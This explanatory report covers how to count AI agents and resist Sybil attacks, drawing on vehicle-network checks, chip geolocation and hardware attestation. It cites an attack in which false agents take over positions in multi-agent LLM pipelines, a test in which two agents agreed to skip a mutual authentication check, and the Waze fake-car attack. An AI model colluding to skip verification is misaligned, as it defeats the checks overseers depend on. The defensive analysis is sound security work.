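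| Bodies are costly | Yes | Partly. Servers cost money, but an extra agent on a server costs little | The price of a false identity can be very low |
| Position matters to the claim | Usually | Rarely | A false position does not disprove the claim |

When cars report a false traffic jam, each one claims to be on a particular road, so showing that it isn't there disproves its report. An agent that votes on a platform's rules makes no claim about where it is, so even a perfect position check could help the platform only by showing how many participants there are. Some agents do make claims about location, such as one that promises to keep a customer's data in Germany.

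### How agents and machines fail to match

*Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent on a blockchain by five fields: an identifier, a set of keys, a list of capabilities, a reference to an AI model and a level of autonomy. None of these is physical, and one operator could fill them in a hundred times for agents on the same machine.

The parts of an agent can be on different machines. A language model chooses each step, and a control program passes on the model's instructions, which are often carried out in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. The model often belongs to a different company from the one running the agent.

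Suppose a model has 400 billion parameters of one byte each. It needs 400 gigabytes of memory, so it doesn't fit on a chip with 80 gigabytes. The provider spreads it over a server with eight such chips, which leaves 240 gigabytes for agent sessions. Each session needs a cache of intermediate results, and *ServerlessLLM* (2024) puts the typical size at one to tens of gigabytes. At 5 gigabytes each, the server can hold 48 sessions at once.

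If the provider divides every layer of the model among the eight chips, each chip does an eighth of the work for all 48 agents, and no chip holds a complete agent. Counting servers gives one participant, counting chips gives eight, and counting sessions gives 48. *How to Count AIs* adds that one conversation may use a changing set of chips in several data centres, even on different continents.

This mismatch can make a position check worse than no check. On the trade platform from the first section, one firm has ten agents and seven other firms have one each. Suppose the seven honest firms rent space in the same data centre, while the first firm rents a server in each of ten regions. If the platform allows one vote per location, it treats the seven honest agents as one Sybil attacker and the ten dishonest ones as ten separate parties. The first firm's share of the vote rises from 59 per cent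 (10 of 17) to 91 per cent (10 of 11).

The platform could allow more agents at each location, much as Newsome and colleagues suggested capping the number of devices in a region. But it would have to allow seven per data centre to admit all the honest firms, which would let the first firm register 70 agents across its ten regions. This is less of a problem on roads, because only so many cars fit on a stretch of road. Measuring positions more precisely would not help, since honest rivals can share a server.

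### Why the visible address may belong to a gateway

A radio receiver picks up the same wave that left the sender's antenna. On the internet, each router reads a message and sends it on as a new signal. The physical properties of the signal that reaches the verifier therefore depend only on the last cable or wireless link, which is usually the verifier's own. Of the measurements that vehicles use, only reply time still depends on the distance to the sender.

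The internet address on a message is not a reliable substitute for a position check. A company's agents often connect to the internet through a gateway, which forwards their messages under its own address. A hundred agents may share that address, and some gateways serve many unrelated companies. An operator can also send one agent's messages through gateways in several countries, so that the agent appears to be in all of them.

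Even on a single machine, the program that holds a connection may not be the agent. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that copies agents' sandboxes. A separate proxy program holds the connections to the language model, because copying a program while it holds a live connection is unsafe. Anyone who traced one of these connections would find the proxy.

Systems of cooperating agents can make a similar mistake internally. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues found that current frameworks identify an agent by its position in the workflow (*Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, 2026). For example, any program that answers in the "researcher" position is treated as the researcher. If a request fails and the system retries it, a different program may answer unnoticed.

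The researchers found this weakness in 77 of 147 recorded runs on two sets of test tasks. Those runs had no attacker, so they show an opportunity for substitution, not actual attacks. In a ten-agent system that the researchers built, false agents took over up to two of three parallel positions. Agents further along accepted the false output and passed it on 76 to 78 per cent of the time. The attack harmed the final answers less than some other attacks did, apparently because reviewing agents filtered out some of the false material.

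Giving each agent its own key would prevent an outsider from taking over the agent's position, but it would not reveal that one operator held the keys to three of the positions.

### What copying, pausing and moving do to a journey

Footprint and later schemes identify a car by its journey. This works because a car that passed a roadside unit at nine o'clock is still one car at ten, and must have travelled along the roads in between. Neither has to be true of an agent, because engineers have built tools for copying agents and moving them between machines, mainly to try several solutions at once and use hardware efficiently.

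*TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that copies a running sandbox with all its programs, memory and files. The copies share memory until one of them changes something, so an extra copy takes up little space at first. In a chip-design task, the system cut the time to make a copy from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds. Dong and colleagues' system can make 64 copies of a prepared sandbox in 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, so all 64 take at most about a third of a second. Each copy still needs a language model to direct it, so running the copies takes more computation than making them.

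All 64 copies have the same past, so if the sandbox contained a record of good work and the key that signed it, every copy has both. A car's record is good evidence about the car because a car can't split in two, but an agent with a year of honest work can become 64 agents that all have the same record.

Guo and colleagues' system can pause a copy by writing its memory to disk, free the machine for other work, and later restart the copy where it left off. Unlike a parked car, which still takes up a parking space, a stored agent needs no processor. One server could therefore maintain a thousand identities and restart each one only when somebody contacts it. Testing every identity at the same time, as Douceur advises, would expose some of them, but the server in the earlier example could still answer for 48 at once.

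Agents can also move faster than any vehicle. *TimeTravelContainer* can start a sandbox on a second machine before its memory has arrived, and fetch the rest from the first machine as programs need it. For a while, the sandbox runs on one machine while much of its memory is still on the other, so it has no single position to verify.

Moving a conversation with a language model can take even less data. *ServerlessLLM* sends only the text, as a list of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and the destination rebuilds the cache from them. The tokens are typically tens to hundreds of kilobytes. Sending 300 kilobytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 2.4 milliseconds, plus the travel time. Rebuilding the cache for 1,000 tokens takes about as long as writing 100 new ones, or two seconds for a model that writes 50 tokens a second. The destination must already have the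 model loaded.

*Llumnix* (2024) shortens the interruption further. A conversation's cache only grows at the end, so the system can copy the older parts while the model keeps generating text, then pause briefly to copy the newest part. *Pallas* (2026) uses a similar method to move conversations between computers in a mobile phone network.

A journey check could therefore mistake one agent for several, or several agents for one. Suppose an agent answers one message from Frankfurt and, a few seconds later, another from Singapore. Footprint would attribute the two appearances to different vehicles, since no car could make the trip in that time. If a cloud company moves ten customers' agents from one data centre to another before maintenance work, the ten would have identical journeys and look like one agent.

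### When the cars were only software

At least one large network, the navigation app Waze, has included vehicles that did not physically exist. Waze estimates traffic from the positions drivers' phones report, and it had about 50 million users when Google bought it in 2013. The phones send their positions to a central server over the internet, so no other car has to receive them by radio.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, tested what an attacker could do with this arrangement. They first fed false satellite positions to emulators, programs that imitate a complete phone, but a laptop could run only ten at once. They then worked out how the app communicated with Waze's server and wrote a short script that sent the same messages. With this script, one ordinary server simulated 1,000 cars using 11 per cent of its memory and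 2 per cent of its processing power. Another script could register 1,000 accounts a day.

On an empty road, one slow imaginary car was enough to make Waze report a jam. Where other cars were present, the result depended on numbers. The researchers varied groups of slow and fast imaginary cars and inferred that Waze calculated the speed of traffic roughly as

(speed of the larger group × its size + average speed of all cars × size of the smaller group) / total number of cars

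This formula gives the majority more weight than an ordinary average does. Suppose three real cars drive along a motorway at 65 miles an hour and an attacker adds four false ones at 25. The ordinary average is about 42 miles an hour, just above the 40 at which Waze reported congestion on such roads. The formula gives about 32, so Waze would show a jam.

In the largest test, the researchers simulated 1,000 cars driving along a remote Texas highway at 15 miles an hour. They ran it at night, after checking that no real Waze users were within miles. All the simulated cars used one server and one internet address. A traffic jam appeared on Waze's map after five minutes and stayed for the rest of the hour-long test. Waze could have flagged the shared address, but Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could get around address checks by sending the messages over a mobile phone connection.

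The proposed defence uses Wi-Fi radios to tie each participant to a physical phone. When two cars seem to be close together, Waze would tell one phone to broadcast a random network name and ask the other to report the name it hears. In road tests at about 65 miles an hour, this worked 98 per cent of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10 per cent of the time beyond 140 metres.

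Each successful position check links two accounts, and over time the links form a network of drivers who have met. A script can't be physically near another driver, so false cars connect to real drivers only through phones that the attacker drives around. The SybilRank algorithm starts from a few trusted points, such as known Wi-Fi hotspots, and follows short random paths through the network. Few links lead to the false cars, so the algorithm rarely reaches them and ranks them low.

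Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 real drivers and 1,000 false cars. They measured the chance that the algorithm would rank a random false car below a random real one, where 100 per cent is perfect and 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The figure stayed above 98 per cent when the attacker used one real phone, even after 50,000 links to real drivers. The attacker needed at least 500 phones to bring it down to 50 per cent. The defence therefore reduced the attacker's advantage from a thousand or more false cars per server to about two per phone. The defence was somewhat weaker against small groups, at 90 per cent for 20 false cars.

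The simulation used an artificial pattern of encounters because the researchers had no suitable records of real ones. It also seems to overstate the number of phones an attacker would need. The test proves only that some device near the first car received the network name, and that device could pass the name to any number of scripts. One phone could create links for hundreds of accounts, especially if it used different accounts on different days. Waze would have to limit how many accounts could answer from one place, or use a test whose answer is harder to relay.

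Hosted agents could not use this defence even if it worked perfectly. Drivers pass strangers and gradually form links across a whole city, but a server has the same neighbours for years. A network of encounters between servers would therefore show which machines share a building, but little about who runs the agents on them.

### Can a program have an identity of its own?

If machines are the wrong thing to count, a platform might try to tell the programs themselves apart by how they behave. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) starts an agent many times from the same instructions, asks each run for its name or role, and compares the answers with the expected ones. The score is high if nearly all the answers match. This helps check that an agent has a stable character, but it does not distinguish one copy from another, because copies that all describe themselves in the same way get a perfect score.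 An operator who wanted ten agents to seem different could give them ten sets of instructions.

*How to Count AIs* proposes grouping programs by their goals and compares them to identical twins. If each twin cares only about herself, the law has to punish the one who did wrong. If they are equally happy when either succeeds, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law should treat them as a single agent. On this view, the firm's ten agents probably count as one because they all serve the firm's interests. The platform wants this result, but it can't observe goals directly, and agents instructed to hide a shared goal would be hard to group.

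A third approach ties the program to a cryptographic key. Ordinarily, a key shows who signed a message but not which program produced it, so an operator can replace the program and keep the key. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, prevents this by calculating the weights of an agent's neural network, the numbers that determine its behaviour, from its private key:

W = HKDF(k, tag)

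Here k is the private key, tag is a fixed label, and HKDF is a standard function that expands a key into a long series of random-looking numbers. The same key always gives the same weights W, and different keys almost certainly give different ones. The system works in two stages:

1. At registration, the owner supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. It proves that the agent's public key and its weights both come from the same private key. A blockchain stores the public key and a hash of the weights.
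2. At every later step, the agent proves that it calculated its new state from the last recorded state, using weights that match the stored hash. It signs the result with its key.

If the operator substitutes other weights, the hash no longer matches and the blockchain rejects the step. The blockchain also accepts only one continuation from each recorded state. When Suzuki submitted two competing updates for the same agent, one succeeded and the other failed. This solves part of the copying problem, since 64 copies that share a key can't each extend the same history separately, though they could still take turns extending it.

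Suzuki ran one such agent for 166 steps over 2.36 days on a public test blockchain, with no rejected steps. The network had only 416 weights, all random and untrained, and each step took about 39 seconds to prove on a graphics card. A useful language model gets its weights from training, and thousands of agents may share them, so the method does not apply directly. For agents based on language models, Suzuki suggests signing the sequence of prompts and memories instead, so an agent could keep its identity even if the underlying model changed.

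None of this prevents an operator from creating more agents, because anyone can generate another private key. Registration took about 48 seconds of computing on one graphics card. At that speed, the firm could register its ten agents in eight minutes, or nearly 1,800 in a day. Each would have different weights, a separate history and a valid proof. Suzuki lists dummy registrations among the possible threats and notes that the attacker bears their cost, which is small. Suzuki also states that the method does not identify a human operator or a physical host.

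### Agents that have a radio of their own

The vehicle checks still work for agents with physical bodies, such as delivery robots, drones and self-driving cars. Huang and colleagues designed theirs for robots, and Cui and colleagues designed theirs for drones. These agents also make claims that depend on position. A robot might falsely report a queue at a charging station so that others go elsewhere, just as a driver might falsely report a traffic jam.

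These checks have to measure the robot's own radio signal, and the verifier has to be close enough to receive it. If a robot reports to a distant server over the internet, as a phone running Waze does, the server can't measure the robot's signal and has to rely on devices nearby.

The checks also count robots, and one program may control several. Suppose a program in a data centre controls 20 delivery robots, and all 20 report that a street is blocked. A radio check can confirm that 20 robots are there, each with its own camera. That makes the report more credible than one robot's report under 20 names, although all 20 could repeat the same mistake if the program misreads the images. If the robots instead voted on who may use the pavement, the company that runs them would get 20 votes.

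The program may move while the robot stays where it is. A system like *Pallas* could transfer the robot's conversation with its model to a different computer without changing the signal from the robot's antenna. A check on the robot's position would give the same result, but it wouldn't show where the decisions are made.

Robots would again be vulnerable to Sybil attacks if they voted on which of their neighbours to trust. *Securing Vehicle-to-Everything (V2X) Communication Platforms* identifies this weakness in a scheme that rates vehicles by vote, since false vehicles can vote too. A robot should therefore give more weight to its own measurements than to its neighbours' votes.

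## Can signal timing show where an agent's hardware is?

Of the measurements vehicle networks use to check position, only reply time still depends on the sender's distance when messages travel over the internet. Nothing travels faster than light, so a quick enough reply proves that whatever sent it was nearby. A verifier can use this to narrow down where a machine could be, and sometimes to show that two identities can't be on the same machine.

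### Distance bounding

Thieves can steal a car with keyless entry by relaying radio messages between the car and its key. One thief stands by the car and another by the owner's front door, and their equipment passes the car's challenge to the key indoors and the key's reply back to the car. Both messages are genuine, so checking the cryptography doesn't detect the relay. Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed a defence against such attacks in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). The verifier (here, the car) times the replies and calculates the greatest distance away the key could be.

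One version works as follows:

1. The key chooses a secret series of random bits and sends the car a commitment, a value that hides the bits but prevents the key from changing them later.
2. The car sends one random bit. The key returns the same bit if its next secret bit is 0, and the opposite bit if it is 1. They repeat this perhaps 20 times, and the car times each exchange.
3. The key reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the whole exchange.

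Each reply depends on a challenge that the key hasn't seen before, so a distant key can answer early only by guessing. Its chance of guessing right 20 times is about one in a million. The replies are simple because radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so a key that took one microsecond to work out each reply would seem 150 metres farther away.

Over the internet, the verifier uses landmarks, which are servers at known positions. Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of c, its speed in empty space, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark gets a reply after a round-trip time ρ, the machine that replied is at most

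r = ½ × ρ × ⅔c

away, or 100 kilometres for every millisecond.

The reply time places the machine somewhere in a disc around the landmark. With several landmarks, the machine has to be where all the discs overlap. If a machine replies to landmarks in Paris and Frankfurt after 3 milliseconds each, it is within 300 kilometres of both. It could be in Luxembourg, which is about 290 kilometres from Paris and 190 from Frankfurt, but not in Brussels, which is about 265 kilometres from Paris but almost 320 from Frankfurt.

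Signal timing can show that a machine is near a verifier, but not that it is far away. A host can delay its machine's reply to make it seem farther away, but it can't make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. Indirect cables and busy routers add delay too. A machine that takes 100 milliseconds to answer a verifier in Frankfurt could be anywhere within 10,000 kilometres, including in Frankfurt itself. To show that a machine isn't in Shanghai, a verifier needs a reply fast enough to place it somewhere else.

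A platform that relied on timing would therefore have to treat a slow reply as a failure, which would penalise honest participants with poor connections. If a home broadband line adds 10 milliseconds, the disc's radius grows by 1,000 kilometres.

The two-thirds figure is also an assumption about the attacker's equipment. Signals travel at close to c in microwave links and hollow-core fibre, so a host with such a link could be up to 150 kilometres away for every millisecond of round-trip time. A cautious verifier would increase every radius by half.

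### What timing shows about the number of machines

Suppose the trade platform challenges two agents at the same moment. One answers a landmark in Frankfurt after 3 milliseconds, and the other answers a landmark in Singapore after 5. Whatever answered Frankfurt was within 300 kilometres of it, and whatever answered Singapore was within 500. One device could have given both answers only if the cities were at most 800 kilometres apart. They are about 10,300 kilometres apart, so at least two devices answered.

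In general, landmarks v and w have heard from different devices if

d(v, w) > r_v + r_w

where d is the distance between the landmarks and r_v and r_w are the radii of their discs. If k identities each have a disc and none of the discs overlap, at least k devices answered.

The challenges don't have to be exactly simultaneous to count machines, because moving a server from Frankfurt to Singapore takes hours. But software can move between servers faster, so the agent in the previous section that answered from Frankfurt and, seconds later, from Singapore would correctly count as two machines, even though it was one agent.

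The platform cannot tell from overlapping discs how many machines there are. Two identities that both reply from Frankfurt could be on one server, or on two servers in rival companies' buildings. To tell apart two machines 100 metres from each other, the platform would need round-trip times that add up to less than a microsecond, and an ordinary server takes longer than that to handle a message.

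Timing therefore gives only a minimum. Like the one-vote-per-location rule in the previous section, it favours a firm with scattered servers and undercounts honest firms that share a data centre.

Machines in different places may still act on behalf of one program. A timed reply has to come from a small program that holds the agent's key, because the language model is too slow. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 20 milliseconds for a single token, which would add 2,000 kilometres to the disc's radius. An operator could put one key on each of ten cheap servers in ten cities and run the model for all of them somewhere else.

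### Measurements on rented chips

In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay tested how closely timing could locate AI chips they had rented from cloud companies (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*). Customers normally have to take the cloud company's word for where a chip is.

In the first test, a machine said to be in Sofia exchanged messages with 30 landmarks. The tightest limit from the timings placed it within 3,168 kilometres of a landmark, which ruled out Tokyo and New York but not Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay report rejecting 9 of 11 false sites, but their list contains ten, and only Reykjavik passed. They had to use other evidence, such as which company provided the internet connection, to settle on Sofia.

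Only about a dozen discs of that size fit on the Earth's surface without overlapping, so at this accuracy, timing could never prove that more than about a dozen machines exist.

Alpay and Alpay got much better results by sending messages in the other direction, from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices called probes. They used it to locate two Nvidia chips, a V100 and a newer B200.

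| Test | Landmarks that responded | Radius of tightest disc | Distance from claimed site | False sites rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Not given | 9 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km | 11 of 11 |
| B200 | 169 | 79 km | Within 44 km | 11 of 11 |

The accuracy depended mostly on how close the nearest probe was. For the B200, one probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 kilometres. Another of the 169 probes reported a reply in under a millisecond, but its registered position was too far away for that. Alpay and Alpay discarded it and kept the other 168, which agreed with one another. A single probe registered at the wrong position can rule out the machine's true position.

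These are good results for locating a machine whose host isn't trying to deceive anyone. The false sites were also spread around the world, which makes them fairly easy to reject. A false site in a neighbouring country would have been a harder test.

### Relays and colluding machines

A dishonest host can make a machine seem to be somewhere else by using a relay, an intermediary that answers or forwards challenges. Suppose a chip is in Shenzhen but its owner claims it is in Singapore, about 2,600 kilometres away. A relay in Singapore that forwards each challenge to Shenzhen and waits for the answer adds at least 26 milliseconds, which makes the disc too large to support the claim. But a relay that has a copy of the chip's key can answer immediately, and an operator who controls both machines has good reason to give it that copy.

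Alpay and Alpay argue that they have closed this gap by combining the timing evidence with a fingerprint of the chip, which a relay couldn't reproduce. But a full set of fingerprint measurements on the B200 took about 2.5 seconds, over 3,000 times as long as the fastest network reply. The fingerprint can't have been part of the timed reply, so a relay in Singapore could answer the timed messages while the chip in Shenzhen supplied the fingerprint.

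Brands and Chaum's protocol has a similar weakness if the key's owner takes part in the fraud. The key can send its secret bits to an accomplice beside the car, who uses them to answer the quick challenges. The key can then sign the record from far away.

More landmarks don't solve the problem. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that colluding parties can defeat any position check based on timing alone, even if they can't break the cryptography. For example, suppose two landmarks are 400 kilometres apart and a machine claims to be halfway between them. Each landmark sends half of a puzzle, and both halves reach the midpoint after 1 millisecond. An honest machine there would combine them and reply, and both landmarks would have the answer after 2 milliseconds. Two cheats can match this with nothing at the midpoint:

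1. Each cheat sits between a landmark and the midpoint, 100 kilometres from the landmark, and receives its half of the puzzle after 0.5 milliseconds.
2. Each sends a copy to the other, 200 kilometres away. The copies arrive at 1.5 milliseconds.
3. Each combines the halves and answers the nearer landmark. The answers take another 0.5 milliseconds and arrive after 2 milliseconds, exactly on time.

When a platform counts machines, it can rely on the area where several discs overlap only if one device answered all the landmarks. With ordinary timed replies, the western cheat can imitate a machine 150 kilometres from its landmark by waiting 0.5 milliseconds, while the eastern cheat waits 1.5 milliseconds to match. With other waiting times, they can imitate machines at 200 and 250 kilometres. Two devices that share the keys can therefore pass as three machines, or 30, all in different places. The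 platform has to compare single discs instead, as in the Frankfurt and Singapore example, because each disc must contain at least one real device.

Chandran and colleagues found that position checks can be secure if the landmarks send bursts of data too large for cheaters to store or pass on in full. Other researchers have tried quantum messages, which nobody can copy, but Buhrman, Chandran and colleagues showed in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2011) that colluders who share enough entangled particles can defeat these checks too. However, the known general attacks need an impractically large number of particles.

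A more practical remedy is a secret key that can't leave one piece of hardware. If that hardware itself produces the timed reply, no helper can answer in its place. This makes the check somewhat less accurate, since every millisecond the hardware spends signing adds 100 kilometres to the radius.

### Locating exported chips

The main proposals for using this combination come from export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and officials want to know whether chips sold to other countries stay there. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a system with three parts:

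1. The manufacturer updates the chips' software so that each chip can answer challenges with its own secret key, which secure hardware protects.
2. The manufacturer sets up trusted landmark servers in or near the main data-centre hubs.
3. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, periodically asks a chip's exporter or user to have it contact the nearest landmark. The key shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it is.

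The estimated cost is under $1 million for the software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Developers have built a basic prototype for Nvidia's H100 chips.

Supporters generally claim that timing can identify the country a chip is in, an estimate TechSpot attributes to Tim Fist, a former engineer. The claim seems reasonable given Alpay and Alpay's results, but whether it holds depends on where the landmarks and borders are. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China.

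Avellar and Grunewald also list ways around the system. An attacker could take over a landmark and falsify its measurements, or use fast private fibre to make a chip seem closer. This would work against a system that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but ordinary fibre can't beat the limit in the formula above. The system also can't locate chips that are in transit or switched off, so smugglers could divert them before anyone installs them.

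Inspections have weaknesses too. US prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro fooled inspectors with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number stickers, after the real servers had gone to China. A dummy server couldn't answer a cryptographic challenge. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking timing continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

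### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One sponsor, Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* adds that Alphabet reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way to prevent theft.

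The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chipmakers, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that prototypes exist and that Nvidia has described software-based location checks as technically feasible. It also says the industry creates a Catch-22 by demanding proof that the technology works at global scale before the law takes effect.

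Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

Nvidia's public argument has been more about security. In August 2025 it said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). A location check doesn't need to be able to switch a chip off, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the draft bill avoided mandatory kill switches and excluded consumer hardware. But Nvidia has some reason to worry about where such laws might lead. Foster's original plan would also have stopped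 unlicensed chips from starting up, and he intends to propose operating licences for advanced chips in 2027.

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. It first offered its location software, Fleet Intelligence, as optional for customers (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). On 30 November 2026 it said that cloud companies renting out its chips outside the US would have to use the software, which already covers more than 100,000 chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Three days after the announcement, chief executive Jensen Huang told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had previously said there was no evidence of chip diversion.

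The bill was close to becoming law as of 5 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March, and lawmakers then sought to add it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that congressional leaders expected to release the defence bill within days.

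The Chip Security Act may not lead to timing checks even if it passes. The version that the House committee approved, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism". Timed replies are one option, but periodic on-site audits would also count. Rehman objects that owners could prepare for periodic audits and argues that random ones would be harder to evade.

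All these proposals aim to locate chips, not count agents. A server that proves it is in Malaysia passes the check whether its chips are running one agent or 48, and the agents' operator may be in another country. Export officials face the same problem, because a company in China can use a chip in Malaysia over the internet. The Commerce Department has therefore introduced separate rules on remote access. The News International's *Nvidia announces new chip tracking rules before Jensen Huang's Capitol Hill testimony* (2026) describes them as a way to stop sanctioned countries from using advanced chips through third countries. To enforce these rules, a cloud company has to identify its customers.

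## Can hardware keys and chip fingerprints prove that agents run on different machines?

Internet timing can't distinguish two servers in the same building, but each server contains chips with their own secret keys. If a platform could get a signature from the chip behind every agent and reject repeats, it could count machines without knowing where they were. It might also recognise each chip by small manufacturing differences, which would help if someone had copied a key.

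### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation is a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it is running. Cloud companies mainly offer it for confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts a customer's virtual machine so that the cloud company can't read it. (A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer, and one server can run many.) Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how attestation works on AMD's server processors:

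1. During manufacture, AMD fuses secret values into each processor. A small security processor on the same chip uses them to derive a signing key, which other software can't read.
2. When a virtual machine starts, the security processor calculates a hash of its contents, known as the measurement.
3. A verifier sends the virtual machine a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The virtual machine requests a signed report and supplies 64 bytes to include in it, such as a hash of the nonce and its own public key. The security processor adds the measurement, the firmware version and the chip's identifier, then signs the report.
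5. The verifier downloads the chip's certificate from AMD. It checks that AMD's root key vouches for an intermediate key, that the intermediate key vouches for the chip's key, and that AMD hasn't revoked the certificate. It then checks the signature, nonce and measurement.

The nonce prevents anyone from replaying an old report. The public key lets the verifier recognise later messages from the same virtual machine.

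Intel's system has a similar chain. According to *Proof of Cloud* (2025), one protected program creates the signing key, a second signs a certificate for it, and Intel vouches for the second program. In tests for *EnclaveX* (2026), attesting an Intel virtual machine together with an Nvidia H200 AI chip took only 1.16 seconds on average.

The measurement covers one page of memory at a time:

new hash = SHA-384(old hash, hash of the page, its address, type and permissions)

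Changing a single byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the virtual machine's measurement. But the measurement only covers what the machine contains when it starts. It doesn't include files the machine opens later or code it downloads, so two agents with opposite instructions could have the same measurement.

Even a complete measurement wouldn't show what an agent will do. Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that checking a fixed program can reveal its behaviour, but an AI agent's actions depend on reasoning that nobody can specify in advance. They also cite a test in which two agents instructed to authenticate each other agreed to skip the check in one direction. Attestations should therefore be verified by ordinary software rather than by the agents' language models.

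### Why ten valid reports may come from one server

A valid report proves that a genuine processor is protecting a virtual machine with a particular measurement, but not that it is protecting only one. If the firm on the trade platform runs ten virtual machines on one server, each can get a signed report containing its own nonce. A platform that only checked whether reports were valid would count ten participants.

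Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity* that enforcing a limit of one running copy of an agent requires tying it to hardware. They note that the same agent configuration may run as thousands of processes at once. Current standards can give each process its own credential, which distinguishes the copies but does not limit their number.

Counting virtual machines doesn't give the number of agents either, because several agents can share one. Kurtz and Krawiecka describe the Trusted Agent Platform, which runs multiple agents inside a single confidential virtual machine and combines their measurements.

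AMD's reports can include a chip identifier, so a platform could look for repeats. But some cloud companies don't want to reveal which chip a customer is using. AMD lets them sign reports with a different kind of key, whose certificate leaves the identifier out. Ten reports signed this way could come from one server or ten. To be safe, the platform would have to reject them all, which would exclude honest customers of those companies.

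A cheaper source of keys is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a tamper-resistant chip found in many ordinary computers. *DePIN* (2024) describes such hardware as the most common defence against false participants in networks that collect sensor data from the public. It also lists practical obstacles: developers often use TPMs incorrectly, participants may struggle to install the software, and manufacturers may not want anyone to modify their devices.

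A cloud company can give each virtual machine a virtual TPM, which exists only in software. A platform that accepted virtual TPMs would again be counting virtual machines instead of physical ones, so it has to require a certificate from the maker of a physical chip.

### One registration per chip

These checks also need a rule that each chip may register only once in a given context, such as one platform or one vote. The simplest way to enforce it is to keep a list of chip identifiers. But a chip has the same identifier everywhere, so two platforms could compare their lists and find out which members used the same machine. Hashing the identifier with the platform's name wouldn't prevent this, because anyone with a list of chip identifiers could hash them all and look for matches.

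A one-time tag avoids the problem by using a secret that never leaves the chip. In simplified form, the chip calculates

tag = H(context)^f

where f is its secret and H turns the name of the context into a number. The calculation uses a form of arithmetic in which powers are easy to compute but nobody knows a practical way to work back to f. The chip also supplies a zero-knowledge proof that f belongs to some chip the manufacturer has certified, without showing which one.

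In a toy version, a chip's tag is the platform's number raised to the power of the chip's secret, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose one chip's secret is 3 and another's is 5. If the trade platform's name becomes the number 2, their tags are 8 (from 2³) and 9 (the remainder of 2⁵ = 32). If a second platform's name becomes 3, their tags are 4 and 13. The first chip gets the tag 8 every time it tries to register on the trade platform, so a second attempt fails. With realistically large numbers, nobody could tell that the first chip's tags on the two platforms belonged to one chip.

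Intel's SGX, which protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine, has offered a feature like this. Its signatures could include a pseudonym that showed whether two proofs for the same context came from the same processor. *Proof of Luck* (Milutinovic, Wu and colleagues, 2016) used this feature in a blockchain design. In its "proof of ownership" scheme, the context is a proposed block of transactions, so each processor can support that block only once.

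AMD's reports contain either a fixed identifier or none, so a platform that relied on them would need another way to make tags. A registrar could read the identifier and give the platform a hash of it made with a secret key, much as the motor vehicle department does for pseudonyms in Zhou and colleagues' scheme. But the registrar would know which chip each tag belonged to.

The platform also has to decide how long a context lasts. If every vote gets a new context, nobody can link a member's votes, but the platform can't use the tags to ban anyone. A permanent context allows bans but can also shut out honest users. If the firm rents a server for a day, registers an agent and gives the server back, the next customer can't register from it. If several honest firms share a server, only one of them can join.

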